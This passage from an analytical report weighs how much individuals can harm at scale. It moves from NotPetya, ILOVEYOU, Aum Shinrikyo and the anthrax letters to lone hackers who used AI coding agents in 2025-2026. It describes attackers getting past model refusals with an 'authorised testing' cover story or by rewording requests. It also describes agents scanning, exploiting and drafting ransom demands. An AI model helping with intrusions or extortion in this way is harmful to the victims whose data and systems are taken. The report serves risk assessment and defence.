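The officers also had access to a trusted channel. They had broken into the servers of M.E.Doc, a widely used Ukrainian accounting program, and sent NotPetya to its customers as an update, according to the trade site Smarter MSP. The customers' computers accepted the file because it came from a trusted supplier, as did the faulty update that CrowdStrike's customers received seven years later. Once inside a network, NotPetya spread by itself using EternalBlue, a tool leaked from the US National Security Agency (NSA), and Mimikatz, a 2011 program that demonstrated how to recover passwords from a computer's memory. Microsoft had fixed the flaw behind EternalBlue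 months earlier, but stolen passwords let NotPetya into machines that had the fix.

NotPetya looked like ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. But as the security company HYPR points out, the number each victim had to send with the payment was random, so nobody could have used it to unlock the right machine. The attackers seem to have intended destruction rather than extortion.

The target was Ukraine, but foreign companies with offices there used the same accounting software, and NotPetya spread abroad through their internal networks. The shipping company Maersk had to buy tens of thousands of new computers and servers, which it said cost up to $300 million, according to Fortune (2018). Prosecutors said that FedEx's subsidiary TNT Express, the Pennsylvania hospital group Heritage Valley and a large American drug manufacturer together lost nearly $1 billion. They did not name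 the manufacturer, but Merck had publicly acknowledged an attack on its network that day.

Heritage Valley lost its main computer systems for cardiology, radiology and surgery for about a week. Prosecutors called this a threat to public health and safety but did not allege that anyone died.

Most accounts put the worldwide damage from NotPetya at $10 billion. That figure is an estimate rather than a sum of documented losses. HYPR attributes it to Tom Bossert, a former US homeland security official, without explaining how it was calculated. But Maersk and the three victims in the indictment probably lost more than $1 billion in total, so NotPetya would count as large-scale harm even if the $10 billion estimate were several times too high.

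The Russian officers have so far faced little personal risk. The European Union had sanctioned their organisation in July 2020, as its computer security service CERT-EU noted. But all six officers were living in Russia, whose constitution forbids extraditing its citizens.

### One student and ten billion dollars

A single student wrote ILOVEYOU, a worm that spread by email in May 2000. The worm casts doubt on the conclusion, suggested by Mirai and NotPetya, that individuals can cause millions of dollars in damage but only states can cause billions.

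Onel de Guzman, 23, had been studying at AMA Computer College in Manila. Seasia's *How a Filipino Student Created a Virus That Crippled the Digital World* (2025) reports that he had proposed a thesis on getting Internet access for free, and reworked the code into a worm after the college rejected the idea as unethical. The worm arrived as an attachment that looked like a love letter. When someone opened the attachment, the worm mailed itself to the people in that person's address book, so most recipients received it from somebody they knew. It also overwrote some kinds of files, but de Guzman mainly wanted passwords that would let him use the Internet without paying.

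He later told the journalist Geoff White that he sent out the first messages and went to bed. By the time he woke, the worm had spread around the world and was sending back so many passwords that the server collecting them crashed, according to IT Brew's *The not so lovable computer virus that changed cybersecurity forever* (2025). Defenders largely contained it within a week, partly because every copy included the readable source code.

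Philippine prosecutors charged de Guzman under a law that normally covered credit card fraud and carried a maximum sentence of 20 years. Nextgov's *Love bug charges dropped* (2000) reported that they dropped the case that August. The country had passed a law against hacking in June, but it did not apply to earlier acts. ITPro's *Creator of notorious 'Love Bug' virus comes clean after 20 years* reported that de Guzman admitted two decades later that he had written the worm, and said he had not expected it to reach Europe or America.

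The usual damage estimate for ILOVEYOU is also $10 billion, and it is even weaker than the one for NotPetya. Ryu's *Philippines / Love Bug Indictment* (2000), a Voice of America report, gave that total for "thousands of computers". If that means fewer than 10,000, the average loss would be more than $1 million per computer, which is hard to believe. Sunday Observer's *The Philippine virus that cost the world $10 billion* (2020) gives the same total for tens of millions of computers, or at most about $500 each. BetaNews' *ILOVEYOU Charges Dropped* (2000) put the damage at "millions of dollars". None of the three explains who counted the losses or whether the total includes staff time and delayed work.

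Even if the true figure were a tenth of the usual estimate, one student would have caused a billion dollars in losses. A worm that overloaded office email in many countries could quite possibly have done that much damage, but nobody has shown that it did. Unlike NotPetya, ILOVEYOU has no short list of large victims whose losses would confirm or rule out a total of that size.

### The three attacks compared

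The column for Mirai covers only the botnet that its three authors ran themselves. For NotPetya, the number of people comes from an indictment.

| | Mirai (2016) | NotPetya (2017) | ILOVEYOU (2000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Three | At least four developers, in a larger unit | One |
| Preparation | Probably weeks or months; Jha had run smaller attacks since 2014 | Unknown; the unit's campaign began 19 months earlier | Unknown; it reportedly grew out of a thesis proposal |
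| Special access | None | Servers of a Ukrainian software supplier | None |
| Purpose | Money and grudges | Destruction in Ukraine | Free Internet access |
| Damage | No reliable total | Probably over $1 billion at four victims; often put at $10 billion | From "millions" to $10 billion, with no method given |
| Punishment | Probation, community service and restitution | Indictment and sanctions | None |

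The state's advantage was in the damage done to each machine, not the number of machines reached. De Guzman, with almost no budget, may well have reached more computers than Unit 74455 did. Maersk's $300 million loss, divided by between 20,000 and 90,000 machines, is about $3,000 to $15,000 a machine, compared with $500 for ILOVEYOU on the highest estimate. Maersk is only one victim, and perhaps an unusually hard-hit one, but the gap is consistent with what the two programs did. NotPetya left computers unusable, while most of ILOVEYOU's victims could clean their computers and keep using them.

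The attackers' different purposes explain much of this gap. Jha and his partners needed the hijacked cameras to keep working, and de Guzman needed the passwords to reach him, so none of them had anything to gain from broken computers. De Guzman's success even ruined his own scheme. Unit 74455 had no income to protect, and its attack was deliberate. But the attack may have gone further than the unit intended, since a Danish shipping company's losses did little for Russia in Ukraine. Carelessness may therefore explain part of the foreign losses.

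### What AI could and could not replace

Much of what the Russian unit contributed to NotPetya was labour and skill. Its officers had to write the program, combine it with existing tools, choose a supplier that many Ukrainian organisations relied on, break into that supplier's servers and stay there unnoticed. A talented individual might have managed any one of these tasks, but doing them all takes a range of skills and a lot of patience, which an AI agent could plausibly supply, at least in part. The tools for spreading inside a network also did not depend on the Russian state. The NSA had done the hard work on EternalBlue, and anyone could get it after the leak.

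M.E.Doc's update channel was valuable because many organisations already trusted the company, and nobody could have created that trust by writing code. But the officers gained access to the channel by breaking in, which takes skill. An individual with enough help could in principle do the same to another supplier, and would then have the kind of reach that CrowdStrike had spent years building.

AI would not protect a lone actor from arrest the way a government protected the unit's officers. An officer whose government approves of the attack can work on it for months from a known address, and can stay at home after foreign prosecutors publish his name. Someone working alone has to stay hidden, and longer preparation leaves more traces. Investigators identified Morris, Jha and de Guzman, and de Guzman escaped punishment only because his country had no suitable law. The unit's officers were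 also paid, and their government wanted the damage done. AI can't give a lone actor a reason to spend months on an attack that earns nothing.

AI would also have helped some attackers more than others. De Guzman needed no expert help, because his worm relied on luck and on people opening a letter from a friend. Someone trying to repeat NotPetya alone in 2017 would have had far more use for AI.

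## Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters: a group and an insider who had the motive

The hackers in the previous section don't seem to have set out to kill anyone, but the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo did. It spent about five years trying to kill people with biological and chemical weapons. It had far more money and staff than any lone actor, yet its biological weapons apparently harmed nobody. The American anthrax letters of 2001, by contrast, killed five people. The US government blames them on one scientist, who already worked in a far better laboratory than any the cult built.

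### A cult organised like a government

Aum Shinrikyo grew out of a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara founded in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. By 1995, Bleek writes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, it had about 10,000 members in Japan and several times as many in Russia. According to US Senate staff in the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), the cult had 24 departments modelled on those of the Japanese government, and its Ministry of Science and Technology reportedly had over 300 members. Japanese officials estimated its assets at more than 100 billion yen, or about $1 billion. The money came from members, who handed over their property, and from computer shops, noodle restaurants, sales of Asahara's bathwater and extortion of towns that did not want the cult as a neighbour.

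The cult spent only a small part of this wealth on unconventional weapons, but Bleek says it was willing to spend millions of dollars on them. It also attracted scientists. Masami Tsuchiya, who had a master's degree in organic chemistry, reportedly joined because the cult had better research facilities than his university. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological programme, had studied veterinary medicine and then virology.

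Aum's wish to kill on a large scale developed slowly. Asahara first taught that his followers could prevent a coming apocalypse, then that only they would survive it, and finally that they should bring it about. Bleek dates the last change to 1990, when the cult spent millions of dollars on a parliamentary election and won hardly any votes. By then its leaders had already covered up an accidental death, killed a follower who wanted to leave, and murdered a lawyer along with his wife and baby son. About a dozen people in Asahara's inner circle carried out the attacks. Each crime made the next easier for them. It also made leaving harder, because they now risked prosecution.

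### Failure with biology

In 1990 members of the cult drove trucks around Tokyo and two American naval bases, spraying what they believed to be botulinum toxin, a powerful poison made by bacteria. Nobody seems to have fallen ill, and the authorities noticed nothing. In 1993 the cult tried again with anthrax, a bacterial disease. Neighbours of one of its buildings complained of a foul smell, and police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack two years later. Again there is no evidence that anyone was harmed. Bleek thinks the cult most likely never had a dangerous form of either organism, and would probably have failed at a later stage even if it had.

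For *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), Danzig, Sageman and colleagues looked into the reasons by interviewing and corresponding with former leaders of the cult, some on death row. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) summarises their findings. The first problem was a lack of practical skill. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", which Endo lacked because he had trained on viruses. The cult's laboratory practice was also poor.

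Aum's hierarchy added to its problems. Asahara's senior followers ran the weapons programmes and even drove the trucks, which kept the secret among a few people, but they also exaggerated their progress to please him. The cult also seems to have ignored its own evidence. It went ahead with the sprayings even though mice had survived the supposed toxin and a member who slipped into a tank of it had nearly drowned without showing any sign of poisoning.

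The police interrupted the work several times, mostly without knowing it. In the autumn of 1990 they arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The cult then expected a raid and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities, which the police had not discovered. Danzig and colleagues call the Japanese police "remarkably lax", so even weak law enforcement can set back people with a lot to hide.

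Endo could have used a modern AI model to identify the skills he was missing, and perhaps to help him find out what was going wrong. He already knew that the mice had survived. But a model could not have made Asahara's followers report failures honestly, or stopped them from panicking over an arrest for land fraud.

Bleek warns against taking too much comfort from the case. The cult failed at least as much through bungling as through the difficulty of the task, and a more competent group might not repeat its errors. The cult also returned to biological weapons after each failure, and meanwhile worked on chemical ones.

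### The sarin attacks

Aum's chemical programme killed 22 people in two attacks with sarin, a nerve agent. Members released it in a residential area of the city of Matsumoto on 27 June 1994, and in five carriages of the Tokyo subway during the morning rush hour on 20 March 1995. The Japanese Public Security Intelligence Agency's *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks* gives the official figures as 8 dead and 140 injured in Matsumoto, and 13 dead and more than 5,800 injured in Tokyo. A fourteenth victim of the Tokyo attack died in 2020 after years of severe after-effects, according to ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing*. Older accounts give lower totals, partly because some victims died long afterwards.

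Danzig argued that chemical weapons were easier for terrorists than biological ones, because trained people can rely more on written instructions and less on feel. The cult had such people, and Tsuchiya led its sarin production, but the subway attack still seems to have been rushed. Police had planned to raid the cult on the day of the attack, and Senate staff learned that cult members in the Japanese armed forces had warned it of the raid.

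Neither attack killed enough people to count as large-scale harm. But serious injuries also count under California's statute, and the Tokyo attack almost certainly seriously injured more than 50 people, although the official figure does not separate serious injuries from minor ones. The cult needed trained chemists, a production site and years of work to do this. Its record is therefore evidence that a wealthy group can cause mass casualties with a chemical weapon, but only indirect evidence about what one person could do.

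### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to news organisations and to two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The dead included two postal workers, a hospital employee in New York and a 94-year-old woman in Connecticut, none of whom was an intended recipient. According to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), about 10,000 people took antibiotics as a precaution. Two large mail centres closed, one for more than two years and the other for more than three. Cleaning the Capitol Hill buildings cost $27 million. The summary gives no total, but the full cost was much higher because that sum excludes the mail centres, medical care and investigation.

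The FBI and postal inspectors investigated for seven years and interviewed more than 10,000 witnesses. For part of that time they suspected Steven Hatfill, who had worked at the army's biodefence institute in Maryland, but they later cleared him. They settled on Bruce Ivins, an anthrax vaccine researcher at the same institute. Ivins took his own life in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to seek charges, so no court weighed the evidence. The government stated in *Justice Department and FBI Announce Formal Conclusion of Investigation* (February 2010) that he had acted alone.

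The scientific part of the case was weaker than the government had suggested. Investigators had traced the anthrax to a flask in Ivins's care. *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011), a National Academies review requested by the FBI, found genetic similarities between the anthrax in the letters and the flask that were consistent with the FBI's conclusion. But it also found that investigators had not fully explored other explanations and that the data did not rule out other sources. The review committee's chair told the Associated Press (2011) that the evidence was "not as definitive as stated". The committee did not judge whether Ivins was guilty or review the police work, which included evidence that he had spent late nights alone in the laboratory just before each mailing.

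Whoever sent the letters probably got the anthrax from a laboratory, directly or through someone else, so the doubt about Ivins matters less here than it would in a trial. The committee agreed that the letters contained a strain that laboratories keep for research. According to the Justice Department's summary, nobody has recorded a natural outbreak of that strain since scientists isolated it in 1981. It is less certain that Ivins sent the letters and that he had no help.

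### What an insider already has

According to the government, Ivins started with almost everything that Aum Shinrikyo had failed to acquire. He had the organism, a secure laboratory with the right equipment, and more than 20 years of experience. The Justice Department counted him among the very few anthrax researchers in the country who could have made the material. He had a legitimate reason to be in the building, so he didn't have to deceive or rob anyone to get access. An outsider would have to obtain each of these separately, and could fail or attract attention each time.

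Ivins owed almost all of his capability to the army, which had built the laboratory, bought the equipment and paid for his years of practice. An insider like him can act alone but depends on what an institution has spent decades building, as would an employee with access to CrowdStrike's update channel.

The same access makes an insider easier to find. Once the investigators believed they had identified the flask, they needed to consider only the few people with access to it. They still took years to get that far, and they spent some of that time investigating the wrong man.

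AI would probably have added little to what Ivins could do, because he already had the knowledge. It might matter more for an employee who has access to a laboratory but not much skill, because it would supply the missing skill. An outsider with the same AI would still have no organism and no laboratory.

### A state with thirty thousand staff

The Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Much of it belonged to Biopreparat, which the government created in the 1970s and presented as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, who moved to the United States in 1992, put its staff at about 30,000, at dozens of sites. The country produced hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria, according to the introduction to Eden, Egert and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (2016), a set of scholarly reviews of a book on such programmes.

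In April 1979 a military facility in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax into the air. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson later established that at least 66 people had died. Jacques Hymans, a reviewer in the roundtable, notes that the toll might have reached tens of thousands if the wind had been blowing towards the city.

This leak killed about 13 times as many people as the anthrax letters and three times as many as Aum Shinrikyo's two sarin attacks. It is the only incident in this section that killed more than fifty people. It was an accident in a state programme, and a careless individual without a laboratory could not have caused it. The Soviet Union could cause such harm by mistake because it had already solved the production problems that the cult failed to solve.

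### Why money and staff were not enough

Even the Soviet programme disappointed its leaders. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley explains why in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012) and develops the argument in her 2014 book of the same name, the subject of the roundtable. She argues against the common assumption that anyone with the right materials, documents and equipment will eventually produce a weapon.

She starts by arguing that written instructions are incomplete, because laboratories adapt published methods to their own conditions and seldom record the changes. A newcomer therefore usually has to learn this tacit knowledge from someone who has done the work. The knowledge is also specific to a field, so a specialist in one area of biology may be nearly a beginner in another. Endo, the virologist who tried to grow bacteria, is a good example.

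Much of this knowledge also belongs to teams more than to individuals, because each member knows one part of the work and whom to ask about the rest. A programme can lose its knowledge when people leave or stop talking to one another, even if every document survives. Aum Shinrikyo lost some of its knowledge this way when it moved its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji. The problem also occurs outside biology. In the early 2000s the United States had trouble resuming production of a foam for its Trident missile warheads because the specialists who knew how to make it had retired.

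If knowledge depends on cooperation, whatever discourages cooperation also holds back the science. Secrecy and fear both do this. People who may not discuss their work cannot correct one another, and in the Soviet Union, rigid planning and political pressure led some scientists to falsify results. The Iraqi and South African programmes chose people for loyalty over competence, and neither produced a working weapon. The American programme had fewer of these problems, but it was poorly coordinated and had low priority, and after almost three decades it still had no weapon that suited the military.

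Hymans concludes that the idea of a lone terrorist making a true weapon of mass destruction in a basement is "a complete Hollywood fantasy". But he also makes the most serious criticism of the book, that it never clearly defines success. An army wants a weapon that is predictable and spares its own troops. Someone who only wants to kill many people needs neither, and so has an easier task in that respect. Sverdlovsk supports his point, since anthrax from a programme still struggling to make a proper weapon killed dozens of people there.

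Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that an organism is not yet a weapon, and that by a working weapon she meant one that can cause mass casualties when delivered. By that standard, the United States and the Soviet Union succeeded, while Iraq, South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo did not. Her reply is consistent, but the anthrax letters would hardly count as a weapon on her definition, even though they killed five people and closed a mail centre for more than three years. Her argument is strongest for very large attacks and weaker for those around the legal threshold of fifty deaths.

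The argument also fits one person less neatly than it fits a programme. A lone actor doesn't suffer from rivalry between departments or from subordinates who hide bad news, but has no team to learn from and must be just as secretive. For an outsider, these disadvantages are probably much larger than the advantages. An insider avoids them, having learned the work openly from colleagues before turning to crime.

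People disagree about whether AI changes this. According to a summary of a podcast from George Mason University (2024), where she teaches, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley did not think that AI removes the barrier, because new tools create new problems that require new expertise. She was speaking in January 2024, when models were far weaker than they are now. Her general point, that a tool does not train its user, may well still hold. But a model that can keep answering questions about a failed experiment is more like a colleague than a manual, and only experiments with people working in real laboratories can show how closely its help matches a colleague's.

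### What attackers have done with chatbots

Some people have already used AI for much simpler attacks. On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a serving US Army special forces soldier, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas just before the vehicle exploded. Seven people suffered minor injuries. Las Vegas police said he had used ChatGPT while planning the attack. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said the chatbot had given him only information already public on the internet, along with warnings against illegal acts.

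In May 2025 Guy Edward Bartkus bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The explosion killed him and injured four other people. Federal investigators said he had consulted an AI chat program about explosives. Prosecutors said he also had human help, and charged another man, Daniel Park, with supplying materials. Park died in custody before trial.

The role of AI is least clear in the deadliest of these cases. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then committed suicide. OpenAI disclosed that it had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 because of violent content, and had decided at the time not to alert the police. The ban is evidence that the attacker had written to the chatbot about violence, but it does not show that the chatbot's answers made the shooting easier. People carried out many similar shootings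 before chatbots existed.

All three attackers chose guns or explosives. This fits a common view among terrorism researchers, who expect AI mainly to strengthen conventional violence, especially by individuals. They think a chatbot saves an attacker planning time, or encourages someone who might otherwise have given up, but seldom leads them to an unfamiliar weapon. Philip Egert gave one reason in the roundtable, years before ChatGPT. He said terrorists compare weapons by cost, speed and certainty, so a biological weapon that might work at some distant date is less attractive than explosives that will work next week.

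If the researchers are right, AI could add to the number of deaths from terrorism without causing any single attack as large as the American statutes describe. The three cases are too few to establish even this. So many people now use chatbots that some attackers would have used one even if its answers were useless. Nobody knows what the same attackers would have done with a search engine, so nobody knows how much the chatbots helped them.

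### How much the record says about motive

Amodei listed both Aum Shinrikyo and Ivins as exceptions to his rule that capable people rarely want to cause mass death. The cult is a true exception, because some of the trained scientists it recruited took part in mass murder. They came to want this only after joining, through Asahara's teaching, the group's isolation and years of shared crimes. A lone actor has no such group, although online communities, and perhaps chatbots, may supply some of the same encouragement.

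Ivins is a more doubtful exception. The Justice Department believed that he wanted to save his vaccine research, which was close to losing its support and recovered after the attacks. Two of the letters advised the reader to take penicillin. If the department was right, Ivins was willing to risk strangers' lives but did not aim to cause mass death. In that case, skilled people with ordinary grievances are also a risk, and they may be more common than skilled people who want to kill thousands.

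Beliefs about difficulty also affect what people try. Ayman al-Zawahiri, then deputy leader of al-Qaeda, wrote that the group became interested in biological weapons because its enemies kept repeating how easy they were to make. After his own failures, Asahara decided that the American warnings were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. If people come to believe that AI has made such weapons easy to make, some may try who otherwise would not have, even if the belief is false.

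The record is too small to give a reliable estimate of the chance of success. Bleek counts Aum Shinrikyo's programme and the anthrax letters as the only two known attempts of their kind by anyone other than a state, and neither killed dozens of people with a biological weapon. If each had had, say, a 78% chance of doing so, both would have failed about one time in twenty (0.22 × 0.22 ≈ 0.05), so two failures cannot rule out a chance that high. The reasons for the failures are more informative than their number. Aum Shinrikyo lacked practical skill and honest reporting, and the sender of the letters, who evidently had the skill, used it on a handful of envelopes.

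## Single hackers with AI agents, 2025 and 2026

Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons programme failed partly because the group lacked skills that people learn only in a laboratory. A hacker, by contrast, works almost entirely on a computer, and an AI agent can do much of that work. Since the summer of 2025, model developers and security companies have published detailed accounts of intrusions in which one person apparently used AI agents to attack many organisations. In some cases investigators could read the attacker's instructions to the agents, so they had unusually good evidence of how much of the work the AI did.

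### Extortion of at least 17 organisations

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) documents an early case in which a cybercriminal used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to steal data from organisations and threaten to publish it unless they paid. Anthropic counted at least 17 potential victims in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The stolen files included patient records, bank details and social security numbers. Most ransom demands were between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin.

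The agent worked at every stage. It scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weak ones, helped during live break-ins and disguised malicious programs so that antivirus software would miss them. It also studied the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. But the human had given it a file of preferred techniques and a cover story about authorised security testing. Someone who can write such a file probably already knows a lot about intrusions. The case is therefore better evidence that AI can speed up a capable criminal's work than that it can make a beginner capable.

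Anthropic found the operation on its own service, banned the accounts and began building a detector for similar activity. It reported no ransom payments or arrest and did not estimate what the attacker had spent.

### A beginner and 14 companies

The best evidence about a beginner comes from a hacker who broke into a server in early 2026, stored his tools on it and used it as a base for further attacks. The server's owner noticed, copied his working files and gave them to the security researchers at OALABS. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes more than 1,000 sessions, most with Claude Code and some with Codex, OpenAI's equivalent. The files documented breaches of at least 14 companies.

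The attacker's instructions were often vague. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) quotes "recon this" as typical. Claude then looked for exposed services and possible weaknesses, wrote the code to exploit them, and collected data and passwords. After each success it drafted a report estimating what the stolen data might be worth. In one session it ranked the victims by likely ransom in a document titled "Goldmine".

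He probably paid little or nothing for this help. His copy of Claude belonged to a software developer whose server had been broken into on 2 February 2026, and the attacker had archives of other stolen copies. The models were also at least a generation old when OALABS wrote about them.

The logs contain no confirmation that he made any money. He received only ten objections from the two models across all the sessions, mostly when he asked how to profit from the stolen data, and he usually got an answer after rewording the request. But even with that advice, he would still have needed a buyer for the data or a victim willing to pay a ransom. AI may therefore have removed the technical obstacles to his crimes but not the difficulty of making money from them.

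The AI's help also did not keep him from revealing his identity. He asked Claude to improve his CV, which contained his full name, location and education. He later confirmed his home internet address while investigating a possible break-in on one of his own machines. The researchers believe he is a young man in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia.

### The theft of political records

In the spring of 2026 a French-speaking hacker used Claude against European political parties, media, think tanks and the companies that supply their software. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) calls the attacker a hacktivist, meaning a hacker with a political motive. The hacker got into at least 14 of 42 targets, and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions from one of them, a platform for managing political campaigns. Other victims lost lists of party donors and members,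 a mailbox of 15,000 messages, and student applications, some of them from minors.

This hacker did more technically than the man in Addis Ababa. With Claude's help they developed and tested an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a common program for running websites. The attack worked on at least four sites. They also tampered with one victim's backups, presumably so that restoring the site would let them back in. A set of agents scouted targets, reviewed code and checked the findings of different models. Anthropic does not say what the hacker could do before using Claude, so readers cannot tell from its account how much of this ability came from the model.

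The hacker ran the campaign for a month using stolen API keys, which are codes that let a program use a company's model and bill the key's owner. The owners therefore paid for the attacks, and the hacker's traffic blended in with theirs. Anthropic observed and disrupted the hacker's use of Claude but did not publish a name.

The hacker also built a search engine that combined the stolen records with tens of millions of entries from other leaks, and published it on the dark web. According to Anthropic, one person created the entire platform. Anyone who found it could search by name for people linked to the targeted political movement. The harm to these people is hard to express in dollars. Being listed could lead to harassment or violence years later, when it would be difficult to trace an assault back to the theft.

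### A hundred companies for $5,000

The largest case by number of victims came to light in October 2026. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, had been looking for unprotected control pages of Cairn, a free program that coordinates AI agents. A Cairn user gives the agents a starting point and a goal. The agents post what they discover to a shared board, decide what to try next and continue until they reach the goal or run out of options. Cairn's author says it was not designed for hacking. In *Inside Cairn* (2026), Fagerland reports finding more than 20 unprotected pages that were probably in criminal use, through which he could watch the attacks as they happened.

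According to Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026), the most active user, who wrote in Chinese, broke into websites belonging to more than 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere, the appliance company SharkNinja and the engine manufacturer Cummins. The details that follow come from Claims Journal's reprint of the story, *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026). The campaign began on 25 September, and by mid-October the agents had tried more than 1,200 sites in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. The hacker's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. The agents appeared to run on a mixture of Claude Code and models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The estimated total cost was $5,000, or about $50 for each success and $4 for each attempt.

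A successful break-in typically took around 23 hours, so a hundred would have taken about 2,300 hours. Three weeks are only about 500 hours, so the agents must have worked on several sites at once. A person working eight hours a day would need more than nine months without a day off to match that. An expert might need fewer hours for each site, but the same $5,000 also paid for about 1,100 failed attempts.

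Some of the agents' work impressed Fagerland, who has almost 30 years of experience. In one case the agents found no weakness in a big company's main application. They then searched public records for related systems, found one with a subtle flaw and, after hours of trial and error, reported that they could run commands on it.

The damage to the victims is much less clear. SharkNinja said the hacker had reached only a separate site with product support information. Deere had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information, and Cummins was investigating a site run by an outside supplier. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker had taken. Fagerland thinks the aim was to gain lasting access to online shops and payment systems and make money from it later. Breaking into a company's website may not give a hacker access to the systems that run its factories or hold its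 accounts, so the number of companies makes the campaign sound more damaging than the evidence shows. Neither Reuters nor Fagerland named the hacker.

### What the hackers could have done without AI

Nobody can rerun these campaigns without AI, so any estimate of how much difference it made is a judgement. Hackers automated attacks on large numbers of systems before AI agents existed, as with Mirai, but that approach works only where many machines share a weakness. An agent can study each target separately and adapt, which used to take a skilled person's time.

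The extortionist of 2025 could probably have attacked some of the same organisations without AI, though fewer in a month. A competent programmer with more time could have built the hacktivist's search engine. Without AI, the user of Cairn would have needed a staff to spend a day on each of a hundred sites in three weeks. The man in Addis Ababa seems, from the logs, to have been unable to write the attacks himself, so he probably gained the most relative to what he could do before. He might still have managed some break-ins with ready-made criminal tools.

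A newcomer can also download a free program for directing AI agents that has much of the planning built in, including how to divide an intrusion among several agents. *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (Miessler, 2026) counts 154 of these programs for offensive security work, 14 of which have turned up in known attacks by a total of 26 different groups.

### Do sophisticated attacks still need sophisticated attackers?

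Anthropic concluded in September 2026 that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". It argued that a hacktivist with stolen keys, unconnected criminals and a state espionage operator had each run campaigns that would have required many skilled people a year earlier. It also said that investigators can no longer assume a well-resourced group is behind a sophisticated attack.

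The man in Addis Ababa is good evidence that an unskilled person can now break into real companies. But *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an August 2026 study by Cisco's security researchers at Talos, found that a person's existing skill largely determines what they can achieve with AI. The study examined prompt logs and other files that attackers had left behind. Beginners produced tools that technically worked, but they could do little to improve them. Skilled users built highly effective attack platforms or found one unknown software flaw after another.

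One beginner in the study wanted a tool for denial-of-service attacks and got a basic version from the model, but understood little of how it worked and had to keep persuading the model to help with repairs. This person seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions. Mirai's three creators had controlled at least a hundred times as many devices in 2016, without any AI. Another person in the study knew the bulk email business well but was much weaker at programming. AI built this person a large mailing system, then spent many of the sessions fixing faults it had introduced.

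Another case suggests that success can still depend on human skill even when an agent works alone. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* describes a Chinese-speaking hacker known as knaithe as an individual operator, probably based in Zhuhai. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that knaithe had set up an agent that chose targets, looked for tools and started attacks without human help. But the attacks with confirmed effects involved manual work. Investigators discovered knaithe because the hacker had set up the agent carelessly and it exposed its own files.

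The findings of Anthropic and Talos conflict less than they first appear to. Anthropic says it chose its most notable cases and that they are not typical, so they are evidence of what is possible rather than of what most beginners achieve. Talos worked from files that attackers had failed to protect, so it may have seen a disproportionate number of careless people. Both sets of findings are consistent with AI giving some beginners a serious capability for the first time and giving experts a good deal more.

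Anthropic's claim is convincing if a "sophisticated" attack means one that used to take a team. There is much less evidence that a beginner can now carry out an attack like NotPetya. Anthropic reports that the attacks relied on familiar methods, such as stolen passwords, phishing and systems that nobody had updated. The main change was that they took less labour. People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money, and in several of the most serious break-ins a human directed every step.

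Anthropic's advice to investigators is sound, but experts misjudged who was behind attacks before AI agents existed, as they did with Mirai. Carelessness may now be a better clue to who is behind an attack than technical quality. The man in Addis Ababa gave his CV to the agent he was using for crimes, and the users of Cairn left their control pages open. Fagerland saw no obvious state operation among those pages, and assumes that state hackers know how to secure them. This clue could also disappear if lone hackers start asking their agents to check for such mistakes.

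### Was each of them one person?

The evidence that one person acted alone is strongest for the man in Addis Ababa, because the logs contain his CV and his home internet address. However, the researchers inferred his identity from files, and no court has tested that identification. Anthropic attributes the extortion campaign to a single operator. The company can see accounts, languages and working habits, but it may not be able to tell whether the operator has partners. It also describes a single actor in the political campaign, but the heading of that account refers to "hacktivists".

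The case with the most victims is also the one least certain to be the work of one person. Reuters wrote about one hacker, but Fagerland's own report calls the same activity a "cluster" and a "group". It involved 14 control pages and more than 1,100 attack projects. Analysts put activity into one cluster when the language, targets and instructions match, so several people sharing a set-up would look much the same as one person running it alone. One person could plausibly have managed all 14 pages, since the agents seem to have received the list of targets automatically, but nobody has established that one person did.

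If three people were behind the campaign, AI would still have saved an enormous amount of labour, because the agents did nearly all of the work. Whether it was one person or three matters more for judging what a lone actor can do, because three people can combine their skills and contacts, and one of them may know how to sell what the others steal.

### Counting the reports

By 17 November 2026, *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a dataset started by the security writer Daniel Miessler, listed 289 reported attacks since January 2023 in which someone had used AI or was credibly suspected of it. These include frauds with cloned voices as well as computer intrusions. Some of the attackers are states and gangs, so the total is not a count of lone hackers.

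| Year | Reported attacks | Reports in which AI did attack work | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
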